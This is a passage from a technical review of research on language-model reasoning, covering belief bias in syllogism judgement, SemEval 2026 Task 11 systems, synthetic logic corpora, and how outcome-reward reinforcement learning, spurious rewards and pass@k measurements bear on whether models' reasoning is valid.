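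Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises. They didn't test this, but it could work as follows. Suppose that 80 of every 100 arguments in a corpus are valid, and that 76 of the valid ones and 10 of the 20 invalid ones have true conclusions. Then 88 per cent of the arguments with true conclusions are valid, compared with only 29 per cent of those with false conclusions. A model that can't work out the logic would lower its loss by judging validity by whether the conclusion is believable, just as BERT did by relying on the number of rules.

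### A shared direction inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied how models represent validity and truth by examining their activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They recorded the activations just before a model judged whether an argument was valid, then subtracted the average for arguments it called invalid from the average for those it called valid. The difference is a direction in the space of activations that points from "invalid" to "valid". They obtained a second direction, from "false" to "true", by asking the model whether separate statements were true in the real world.

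The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity between the arrows for validity and truth was between 0.48 and 0.64. The similarity between the validity arrow and the arrows for two unrelated distinctions, one of them between harmful and harmless requests, was between −0.17 and 0.13. Models with more similar arrows for validity and truth also tended to have larger content effects.

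The researchers then tested whether one representation influences the other, which a correlation cannot show. They added the truth arrow to a model's activations when it was about to judge an argument "invalid" and subtracted the arrow when it was about to answer "valid". In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this reversed more than three-quarters of the verdicts. The validity arrow had a comparable effect on judgements of truth.

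This is good evidence that the two judgements share some machinery, but it is less clear what that machinery does. The arrows work mainly in the late layers, where a model is close to producing its answer. "Valid" and "true" are approving words with related meanings, so part of the overlap could come from choosing a word rather than assessing the argument. The comparison with "harmless", another approving word, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A chain of thought greatly reduced the bias but left the arrows about as similar as before, so the model apparently doesn't need separate representations of validity and truth if its written steps have already worked out the answer.

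The researchers also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average activations during the truth task from those during the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference to one layer's activations while the model judged arguments. With the most favourable layer, the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B's immediate answers fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 0.213 to 0.043. But Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent, so it made almost as many errors as before, spread more evenly between believable and unbelievable conclusions.

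### A competition to separate logic from belief

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, devoted Task 11 of its 2026 round to this problem. Teams had to build systems that judge syllogisms in English and 11 other languages, some with irrelevant premises mixed in. Systems ranked higher if they were more accurate and showed a smaller content effect.

The most successful approach on the basic English task was to decide validity outside the language model. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a model to help extract the form of each syllogism, then looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms, and got a perfect score. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also made no errors, in English or in the multilingual version, with a similar system based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini on its own was right about 98.4 per cent of the English syllogisms.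 Its few mistakes included accepting believable conclusions that didn't follow and misreading phrases such as "a number of".

Smaller models were also better at translating arguments into logical formulas than at drawing inferences. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights turn each sentence into a formula, then passed the formulas to a theorem prover, a program that applies logical rules mechanically. This gave 95.8 per cent accuracy in their validation tests, against 84.2 per cent when the model judged the original syllogisms itself. When the model judged the formulas in place of the prover, its accuracy was 79.2 per cent. The formulas still used words such as "computer" as labels, so the model could see what the syllogisms were about.

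Ten of the prover system's 21 validation errors turned out to be mistakes in the answer key. In one case, the premises were that every animal is flightless and every bird is an animal, and the conclusion was that no birds can fly. The key marked this valid argument as invalid. Whatever caused the mistake, a model trained on such labels would learn to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises.

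The content effects in the competition are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the English test had only 191 syllogisms, about 48 for each combination of validity and believability. Because the competition's measure ignores the direction of each difference, chance alone makes it positive. Kartáč and colleagues calculate that, for a system with accuracy a and N syllogisms per combination, but no bias at all, the expected value in percentage points is about

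$$200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

At 98 per cent accuracy and N = 48, chance alone can produce a measured effect of 2.3 points. Gemini's effect was 2.1, which is not evidence that its errors depended on belief. Only four submissions to this part of the competition had effects clearly larger than those of a simulated unbiased system.

Second, a general preference for answering "valid" or "invalid" also affects the competition's measure. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) tested a logic solver that relied on a language model to extract the form of each argument. Extraction errors usually made the extracted argument invalid, so the solver accepted only about half of the valid syllogisms but rejected more than 97 per cent of the invalid ones. Its content effect was very high by the competition's measure, at 26.3 points. Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula, applied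 to the solver's average accuracies, gives −2.1 points, which is almost no influence of belief.

Akinfaderin and Diallo's best system used five combinations of models and prompts, and used the solver only when their answers split three to two. The researchers also found that a chain of thought doesn't always reduce bias. For Llama 4 Maverick, adding worked reasoning to the examples in the prompt raised the measured effect from 3.8 to 10.1 points, although the sample was only 200 syllogisms.

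Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replaced the real-world terms. The model reached 96.3 per cent accuracy without a separate logic program. So a model can learn to judge most syllogisms correctly if beliefs about the world don't help it answer the training examples.

### Text in which the likely step is the valid one

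*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea on a larger scale. A program generates proofs of up to eight steps and writes them in English with randomly chosen content, such as the premise "If a Foo star exists, a Bar star also exists." The model receives the premises and a statement to prove or disprove, and trains on the proof steps with ordinary cross-entropy loss. Every step in these texts is valid, so the likely next step is also a valid one.

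Even from correct proofs, a model could learn a rule too narrowly. If every example of a rule mentioned the Earth, the model could learn that the rule applies only to the Earth. The corpus's random content is meant to prevent this. The corpus also includes premises that almost support a conclusion, such as "if F and G, then H" when only F is known, so H does not follow. In preliminary experiments, Morishita and colleagues noticed that models trained only on complete arguments often concluded H anyway.

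They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 100,000 of these examples, about 0.1 billion tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion in the model's pretraining. Its average score on nine tests of logical reasoning rose from 57.4 to 66.1 per cent. Most of these tests use ordinary words and were written independently of the corpus. Its score improved most on RobustLR, from 49.6 to 81.6 per cent, and did not improve on bAbI, a test of simple deductions. Its average rose from 60.0 to 63.3 per cent in mathematics and from 46.2 to 52.4 per cent in programming, but by less than one point on general tests that depend more on knowledge.

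Such a broad improvement from so little data suggests that the model learned something more general than the patterns of one corpus. It may partly have learned the conventions of logic tests, such as when to answer "neutral" instead of "false", but this would not explain why it also wrote better programs. However, when trained without a method that kept its weights close to their original values, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B performed worse overall than before, presumably because the made-up facts displaced real ones.

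Further experiments with the 8B model tested which features of the corpus mattered. After training on the full corpus, the model averaged 52.2 per cent on the logic tests. Leaving out the misleading premises reduced this to 49.9, and using two rules of deduction instead of about 50 reduced it to 50.4. Cutting the vocabulary from about 100,000 words to 100 did not change the logic score, though the average over all tests fell slightly. Learning when a conclusion does not follow was therefore more useful than seeing each rule applied to varied content.

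### How to tell a rule from a better pattern

A fall in the content effect doesn't by itself show that a model follows rules. A program that answers "invalid" to everything would have a content effect of zero by Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula and be right on about 58 per cent of their syllogisms. High accuracy together with low bias is better evidence, but BERT was highly accurate on SimpleLogic, where beliefs could not bias it, and its answers still depended on the number of rules in the problem.

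A stricter test would use matched pairs. The first problem in a pair would be a SimpleLogic problem with 80 rules, only one proof and the answer yes. The second would replace one rule that the proof needs with an irrelevant rule of the same length. This changes the answer to no but keeps the number of facts, the number of rules and their average length the same. A model that relies only on these features would give the same answer to both problems. It would get half the questions right, the same as random guessing, but would never answer both problems in a pair correctly.

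The test should also include changes that don't affect the logically correct answer, such as shuffling or repeating premises, or replacing a believable conclusion with an unbelievable one of the same form. A model would get credit for a group of variants only if it answered all of them correctly, since an average score can hide inconsistent answers. The problems should come from a generating method that wasn't used in training, because BERT, when trained on a mix of problems from two methods, passed on both but failed on a third. Even then, passing would only rule out reliance on the patterns that the variants disrupt.

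Examining the model's activations can narrow the possibilities further. If a model solves SimpleLogic by forward chaining, some layer should represent that Alice is sad before a later layer represents that she is quiet. Erasing "sad" from the activations should then prevent the model from inferring "quiet", while erasing an unrelated adjective should not.

Kim and colleagues (2025), as described by Akinfaderin and Diallo, identified a circuit in language models that carries out syllogistic inference in three stages, partly by suppressing the term that the two premises share. Other components of the same models encode beliefs about the world and interfere with the result. A model can therefore have a procedure that follows the form of an argument and still give answers that depend on its content. Models also behave inconsistently on very simple problems, which fits this explanation. Jiang,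 Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Inference*, tested leading models on inferences from a single premise, such as from "No A are B" to "No B are A". They found that the models alternated between using the structure of a sentence and matching its surface wording, and handled negation and words such as "all" and "some" inconsistently.

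## How can a reward for the final answer produce reasoning steps?

A model receives an outcome reward once, after the last token, and a correct answer gets the same reward with or without reasoning steps. Even so, reinforcement learning often makes models' solutions longer as well as more accurate.

Abbe and colleagues' result on agnostic scratchpads suggests that the reward can't produce useful steps on its own, so much depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Two theoretical accounts make different assumptions about what the model must learn there.

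### When worked solutions are rare

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) assume that the pretraining data contains complete, correct solutions, but only a few. The model must decide whether the sum of 50 bits is odd or even. The complete solutions give the running result after each bit, while the other training texts give only the answer. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the complete solution is "odd, odd, even, odd" and the short version is "odd".

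As in the earlier parity experiments, gradient descent learns the long version easily but hardly learns the short one. If p is the share of long texts, the pretrained model writes a correct long solution with probability p and otherwise guesses, so its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2. When a quarter of the texts are long, that is 62.5 per cent.

When a quarter of the texts are long (p = 0.25), a program that always picks the most likely token is right only 50 per cent of the time. The most likely first token is the parity of the first bit, because every long solution and half of the short guesses begin with it. The model then has a 60 per cent probability of stopping and a 40 per cent probability of continuing, so the program stops and leaves that token as its answer. It would continue only if p were above one third, and the transformers in the experiments did change their behaviour at about that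 point. At p = 0.25, next-token prediction was still no better than chance after almost 13 million training sequences.

Now suppose that training rewards correct answers. In the simplest method, called STaR, the model writes many responses, a program discards those that earn no reward, and the model trains on the rest with the usual cross-entropy loss. All the long responses survive, but only half the guesses do. The new share of long responses is

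$$p' = \frac{p}{p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This doubles the odds of a long response in every round. A share of 25 per cent becomes 40 per cent after one round, which is above the threshold. If only one text in a thousand is long, nine rounds are enough to pass it. Responses become longer because the long ones are right more often, even though the reward does not depend on length. In the 50-bit experiment, accuracy rose quickly from chance to 100 per cent, and the typical response grew from one token to 50.

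The theorem covers a simpler model, made of linear classifiers and trained with STaR. It assumes that the share of long texts does not shrink exponentially as the number of bits grows. The reward in the theorem checks the whole chain, so a long solution with two errors that cancel out would earn nothing. The evidence for a reward that checks only the final answer comes from the transformer experiments. That reward worked with GRPO and another common algorithm, but STaR became unstable when the sampling was very random.

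Reinforcement learning also failed when pretraining had not taught the long form at all. After pretraining on products of two five-digit numbers, with the working shown in a quarter of the texts, the model's most likely answers were almost always wrong, but reinforcement learning quickly corrected this. With seven-digit numbers and the working shown in a tenth of the texts, pretraining didn't teach the long form in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning had no long-form answers to reward.

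Tsilivis and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama 3.2 3B, which they fine-tuned on school word problems with only 5 per cent of the worked solutions left in. With reinforcement learning, it soon matched a model fine-tuned on all the worked solutions. It then improved further, and its solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples, probably because it was drawing on its original pretraining.

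### Why direct solutions beat wandering ones

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, do not assume that the model has learned any complete solutions, only that it has a slight tendency to move in the right direction. Their task uses two separate chains of equal length:

> 4 → 9 → 2 → 7
>
> 5 → 1 → 8 → 3

The prompt lists the six arrows and then a starting number, say 9. The model writes one number after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and gets a reward if it ends at 7. The direct solution is "2, 7", but "4, 9, 4, 9, 2, 9, 2, 7" gets the same reward.

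Wandering can even be a nearly perfect strategy. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct weights that make the model usually step backwards, sometimes step forwards and almost never change chains. The model eventually reaches the right end, so its expected reward can be as close to 1 as desired, however long its solutions are.

Policy gradient, the kind of reinforcement learning that GRPO belongs to, nevertheless finds the direct solution, because the model is unreliable at the start of training. At any step it may jump to a distant part of either chain, and after that it is equally likely to finish at either end. If h is the probability of at least one such jump, and S is the probability of reaching the right end without one, then

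$$P(\text{right end}) = (1-h)\,S + \tfrac{1}{2}h$$

A model that wanders takes more steps and so has more chances to jump to another chain. Changes to the weights that favour forward steps therefore raise the expected reward, and training reinforces them. The reward has no penalty for length, so the preference for short solutions comes from the risk of jumping. This is why the proof has to assume that the starting model sometimes jumps, because a model that almost never did might already be close to a solution that wanders but succeeds.

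### Why training needs easy examples

The risk of getting lost also limits what the model can learn from long problems. Suppose that it steps forward 90 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to a random number in either chain. From d steps away, it reaches the right end with a probability of

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9^{d}$$

With three steps, the chance of a reward is 0.865. If training reduced the jumps from 10 to 9 per cent, the chance would rise to 0.877, a difference large enough to guide further training. With 200 steps, the same improvement would add only about three billionths, so the rewards would look like coin tosses even though the model was getting better at every step.

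Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end of the chain, the model learns to step forward as reliably as desired, in a time that grows polynomially with the chain's length. It can then solve problems from any starting point, because each forward step requires the same operation. They also prove that if every problem starts at least a certain fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's output stays almost unchanged for a training time that grows exponentially with the chain's length. Easier cases made a similar difference in Frydenlund's path-star experiments.

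The proofs concern a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, some fixed weights and exact gradients. The positive result also assumes that training includes no problems of medium difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this assumption is an artefact of the proof. Learning still succeeded in their experiments when they included such problems and dropped most of the other simplifications.

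They also tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained model. Each problem was a set of equations in which some variables depended on others, and the reward checked only the final value and the format. After training only on problems of complexity 15, the model solved 52.9 per cent of new problems at that level. Training on an even mix of levels 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2 per cent. Training on a mix of levels 1 to 10, all easier than the test problems, still gave 91.6 per cent, but training on very easy problems alone was not enough.

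In a version of the task restricted to a single chain of dependencies, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions by the trained model as first tracing the chain back from the target variable and then calculating the values in order. This is good evidence that a reward for the final answer can lead to an orderly procedure, at least on problems where a disorderly one would seldom succeed.

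### Rewards that ignore the right answer

In both accounts, the reward has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A group based mainly at the University of Washington tested what happens when it doesn't. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 49.4 per cent before training and rose by these amounts:

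| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Results for other model families were very different. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only when the reward depended on the correct answer. Most of the Llama and OLMo models performed about the same or worse after training with random or wrong rewards.

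One clue to the difference is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its solutions. The code was not run, so the model also had to predict its output. It was still right 60.9 per cent of the time with code, compared with 28 per cent without. If training kept only correct solutions, as STaR does, the share with code would rise to 80 per cent after one round. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92 per cent of its solutions but was less accurate with it, so the same selection would lower its share to 88 per cent. In the actual experiments, rewarding correct answers did make this model use code less.

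Rewards assigned by coin toss go to solutions with and without code equally often, so selection of this kind can't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code rose to as much as 95.6 per cent under them. That rise probably accounts for only part of the improvement. If code had remained as accurate as before, using it more often would have added about 10 points, roughly half the actual gain.

Further tests confirmed that code mattered but wasn't the only cause. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training, but the same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score by 21.6 points. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from solutions that contained Python, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still did. They suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them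 still reinforced mostly correct work.

### Why would a coin toss help?

One proposed cause is a limit in GRPO called clipping. The algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its earlier value, and stops lowering it at 0.8 times. For a token with a probability of 85 per cent, the upper limit would be 102 per cent, which it can't reach, so only the lower limit affects it. Random rewards would then tend to make such tokens more likely, strengthening whatever the model was already likely to write. Shao and colleagues found no robust improvement from random rewards when they turned clipping off, although some of those runs improved by chance.

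Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with similar settings and found the opposite. Scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They calculated that, with these settings, clipping was too small a part of the training signal to explain the gains. Random rewards also improved a Llama model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so the effect wasn't unique to Qwen.

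Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit more because random rewards do less damage when most of a model's answers are right. This explains why training is steadier, but not why scores rise. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are right. With correct rewards, the right responses together score 3 points above the group average. By their formula, random rewards reduce that advantage by 3 points on average, to zero, so on average they don't push the model towards right answers.

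Memorised test questions are another possible cause. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model could complete any problems from LiveMathBench, a newer test. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, its performance improved steadily with rewards for correct answers, did not reliably improve with random rewards, and quickly collapsed with rewards for only wrong answers.

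The arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in kind as well as in age, so this comparison doesn't isolate memorisation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from inside the model. During training on wrong rewards, Qwen gave the MATH-500 answers higher probabilities but became worse at predicting the full text. The researchers could raise or lower Qwen's scores on the memorised material by adjusting certain neurons. Llama and OLMo showed no such pattern. However, the researchers classed a question as leaked if Qwen got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also happen for other reasons.

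Part of the gain may reflect a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format sharply reduced the accuracy of the Qwen base models, and that much of the apparent improvement only reversed this drop. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

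None of these explanations covers every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, even though the model almost never wrote code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the question as open because the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

### What a correct reward adds

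Given the random-reward experiments, a higher score on an old benchmark after RLVR is not enough to show that the reward taught a model to reason. The revised summary of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, says that large gains on Qwen models may not be "genuine capability improvements". Training can bring out habits a model learned in pretraining, including recalling an answer as well as working one out. An outcome reward strengthens either habit when it leads to the right answer.

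Correct rewards help more on unfamiliar problems. They had a clear advantage on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions were newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On the new arithmetic problems, where the reward measured how close an answer was to the correct number, the trained model outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the original. Wu and colleagues think the model had learned to combine single calculations, which it could already do accurately, into longer ones. Strengthening existing habits can therefore produce solutions that the original model would rarely have found.

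## Does rewarding correct answers make the reasoning valid?

After RLVR, a model gives more right answers on the first attempt. It may have learned new ways of solving problems, or it may more often write solutions it could already produce. In either case, some of the reasoning behind the right answers may still be invalid. Two groups of researchers tried to separate these possibilities by having models attempt each problem hundreds of times, and they reached opposite conclusions.

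### Hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR by a measure called pass@k. This is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts gives the right answer. To estimate it for one problem, they had the model make n attempts, where n is at least k, and counted the number c with the right answer. A random selection of k of these attempts contains at least one right answer with probability

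$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The measure is the same as ordinary accuracy when the model gets one attempt at each problem. With many attempts, it also counts problems as solved when the model rarely gets them right. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems, before training and after 150, 300 and 450 steps of GRPO:

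| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of problems that the model could solve at all fell slightly. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger models, in programming and in problems with pictures. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

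The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model's existing solutions more likely, adds no new ones, and loses a few. Fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, let the model solve more problems than the base model at every number of attempts tested.

### Counting only valid solutions

With so many attempts, some answers will be right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that printed random numbers in that range would get at least one of 1,024 attempts right on about 64 per cent of the problems. A language model's guesses are presumably right more often than random ones.

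Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if its answer is correct and its chain of thought is accurate and complete. The formula is the same as for pass@k, with c replaced by d, the number of attempts that meet both conditions. Suppose 2 of 16 attempts have the right answer, and only one of these has valid reasoning. At k = 4, pass@k is 0.45 and CoT-Pass@K is 0.25. At k = 1, CoT-Pass@K is the soundness rate, the share of all test questions on which both the answer and every reasoning step are correct.

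They applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version of it. By pass@k, the base model caught up. When only valid solutions counted, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data. On two easier tests, the models differed little, since the base model found valid solutions within a few attempts. RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

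One of the base model's lucky solutions shows what the new measure is meant to exclude. Each corner of a regular octagon is red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to where a red one had been. The model had to count the suitable colourings with two, three and four blue corners, and it got 20, 40 and 46 instead of 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was still correct. Such a coincidence suggests that the model may have seen the answer in pretraining, which is possible for a problem from 2024.

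There were too many solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-weight language model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output as the judge. They ran it three times on each solution and reported results for solutions that passed at least once, mostly or always. Repeating the checks reduces random errors but not the judge's consistent mistakes. The instructions also told the judge to look for missing steps, so a terse solution with a sound idea could fail. This may lower the pass rates of base models more than those of models trained to write at length. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that many models are over-critical when judging solutions and flag trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction.

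Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about luck and read solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those it got right in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed easily guessed problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The samples are small, and the AIME check used a 7-billion-weight model, so these findings don't directly contradict the results for the 32-billion-weight model.

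Human readers also miss errors. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel when it subtracts the second sum from the first, so the final answer is correct.

The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a solution that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. Luck can therefore explain part of the crossing in mathematics, but probably not all of the crossings that Yue and colleagues reported.

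*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if the model's success rate on it reaches a threshold, such as 20 or 80 per cent. Lucky guesses rarely recur that often, but because the method doesn't judge the reasoning, a shortcut that works reliably would still pass.

### How solid are the crossings?

The results for different numbers of attempts come from the same responses, so a crossing between the curves can look more certain than it is. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested whether a trained model was reliably better than its base model with few attempts and also reliably worse with many. Four trained models in Yue and colleagues' study visibly fell behind their base models, but for three of them the difference could have been chance. The fourth passed the test only narrowly, before a correction for the number of comparisons.

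The maximum response length also matters because a base model often runs out of space before it gives an answer, which counts as a failure. On one set of 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR-1.5B clearly fell behind its base model when responses could have up to 32,000 tokens, but not when the limit was about 8,000.

Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. The curves for two models with 1.5 billion weights did cross, with DeepScaleR 7.6 percentage points ahead at one attempt and 2.0 points behind at 128. Two models with 7 billion weights showed no reliable loss. In a separate experiment with up to 4,096 attempts, four versions of a small model trained with GRPO fell behind their base model after about 200 attempts, while a version fine-tuned on worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

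On average, RLVR made hard problems easier, and the losses came from a small minority of them. On 2 to 3 per cent of the problems, the base model had sometimes been right but the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL, solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Trained models still failed on most problems of this kind when given the first part of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens.

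Yang's explanation is that training strengthens whichever answer the model already gives most often. If a model's errors are spread over many answers, the correct answer can still be the most common, but a single frequent error may displace it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise describes success rates moving towards 0% or 100%, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the damage occurs on problems the base model solves only occasionally. On these problems, rewarding correct answers can replace a rare valid solution with a consistent mistake. But Yang's tests checked only final answers, so they don't show how many of the lost correct answers had come from valid reasoning.

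How much a model seems to gain from training also depends on the prompt. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B with a prompt that suppressed its usual thinking, and its accuracy on new problems rose from 44.0 to 70.4 per cent in 40 steps. They got more than half of that gain without any reward, by making a single change to the weights in a direction calculated from the untrained model's own ungraded responses. This change added 13.8 points and made the responses about four times as long, although its size was taken from a trained model. When they allowed thinking again, the untrained model scored 71.4 per cent on a similar set of problems, and a version trained for 100 steps scored 77.4. The remaining gain seems to include better reasoning, since the trained model also recovered more often from errors inserted into a partial solution.

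### Why valid reasoning earns more on average

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours valid reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer. For a given question, let p be the share of responses with valid reasoning. These responses reach the right answer with probability α, and the rest do so with probability β. The main assumption is that α is greater than β.

A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so in a large group the mean reward μ and the standard deviation σ are close to

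$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

Valid responses earn α on average and invalid ones β, so their average advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{valid}] = \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{invalid}] = \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

As long as α is greater than β, training makes valid responses more likely on average and invalid ones less likely.

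Suppose that 30 per cent of the responses use valid reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and the rest use invalid reasoning, which does so 20 per cent of the time. The mean reward is then 0.41 and the standard deviation 0.49, so valid responses have an average advantage of about +1.00 and invalid ones about −0.43.

On a true-or-false question, invalid reasoning reaches the correct answer much more often. With α = 0.95, β = 0.6 and the same share of valid responses, the average advantages shrink to about +0.54 for valid responses and −0.23 for invalid ones. The rewards still favor valid reasoning, but the signal is about half as strong.

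The assumption can fail if a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, and training would then reinforce that bias. A wrong answer key can even reverse the inequality, because it marks the answer reached by valid reasoning as wrong. The theorem also covers only the questions used in training.

The proof works for any property that goes together with right answers, not just valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues themselves replace "valid" with "long" to explain why responses grow longer during training. By the same reasoning, if a model is more accurate when it writes Python code, GRPO would favour writing code. Like these other habits, valid reasoning is rewarded to the extent that it predicts correct answers.

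### Shortcuts that training keeps

The result holds on average, but individual responses can be exceptions. In the first example, 34 per cent of the right answers come from invalid reasoning, and each of these responses has the same advantage, +1.20, as a valid response with the right answer. In the true-or-false example, 60 per cent of the right answers come from invalid reasoning, so most of the responses that training reinforces are invalid.

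Training can also preserve an invalid method indefinitely if the method succeeds often enough. In the first example, the invalid responses could include a shortcut that accounts for 10 per cent of all responses and is right 90 per cent of the time. The other invalid responses, 60 per cent of the total, would be right about 8 per cent of the time. The average for invalid responses would still be 0.2, so the theorem would apply, but the shortcut would have the same average advantage as valid reasoning, +1.00.

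If the share of each kind of response changed only according to its average advantage, training would eliminate the unsuccessful responses and keep the other two kinds in their original ratio of three to one. The model would end up 90 per cent accurate, with invalid reasoning in a quarter of its responses. By then α and β would be equal, and the reward would no longer favour valid reasoning. If the shortcut were slightly more reliable than a long valid derivation, in which the model can make mistakes, the shortcut would eventually replace the valid derivation.

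Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to check solutions by three other models and found flawed reasoning behind 20 to 40 per cent of the right answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome rewards. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers that had flawed reasoning stayed at around 30 per cent. If accuracy rose from 40 to 80 per cent while that share stayed at 30 per cent, valid solutions would rise from 28 to 56 per cent of all responses, as the theorem predicts, but right answers with flawed reasoning would also rise, from 12 to 24 per cent.

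When Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, by contrast, the share of its correct answers that had valid reasoning rose throughout. After about 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial part of its reasoning was still flawed. Outcome rewards can't correct this, because all the advantages are zero when every response in a group has the right answer. The two studies used different models and judges, which may explain why only one found progress.

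*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that, on problems that combine text and images, outcome rewards raised accuracy from 51 to 54 per cent while the reasoning became less reliable.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

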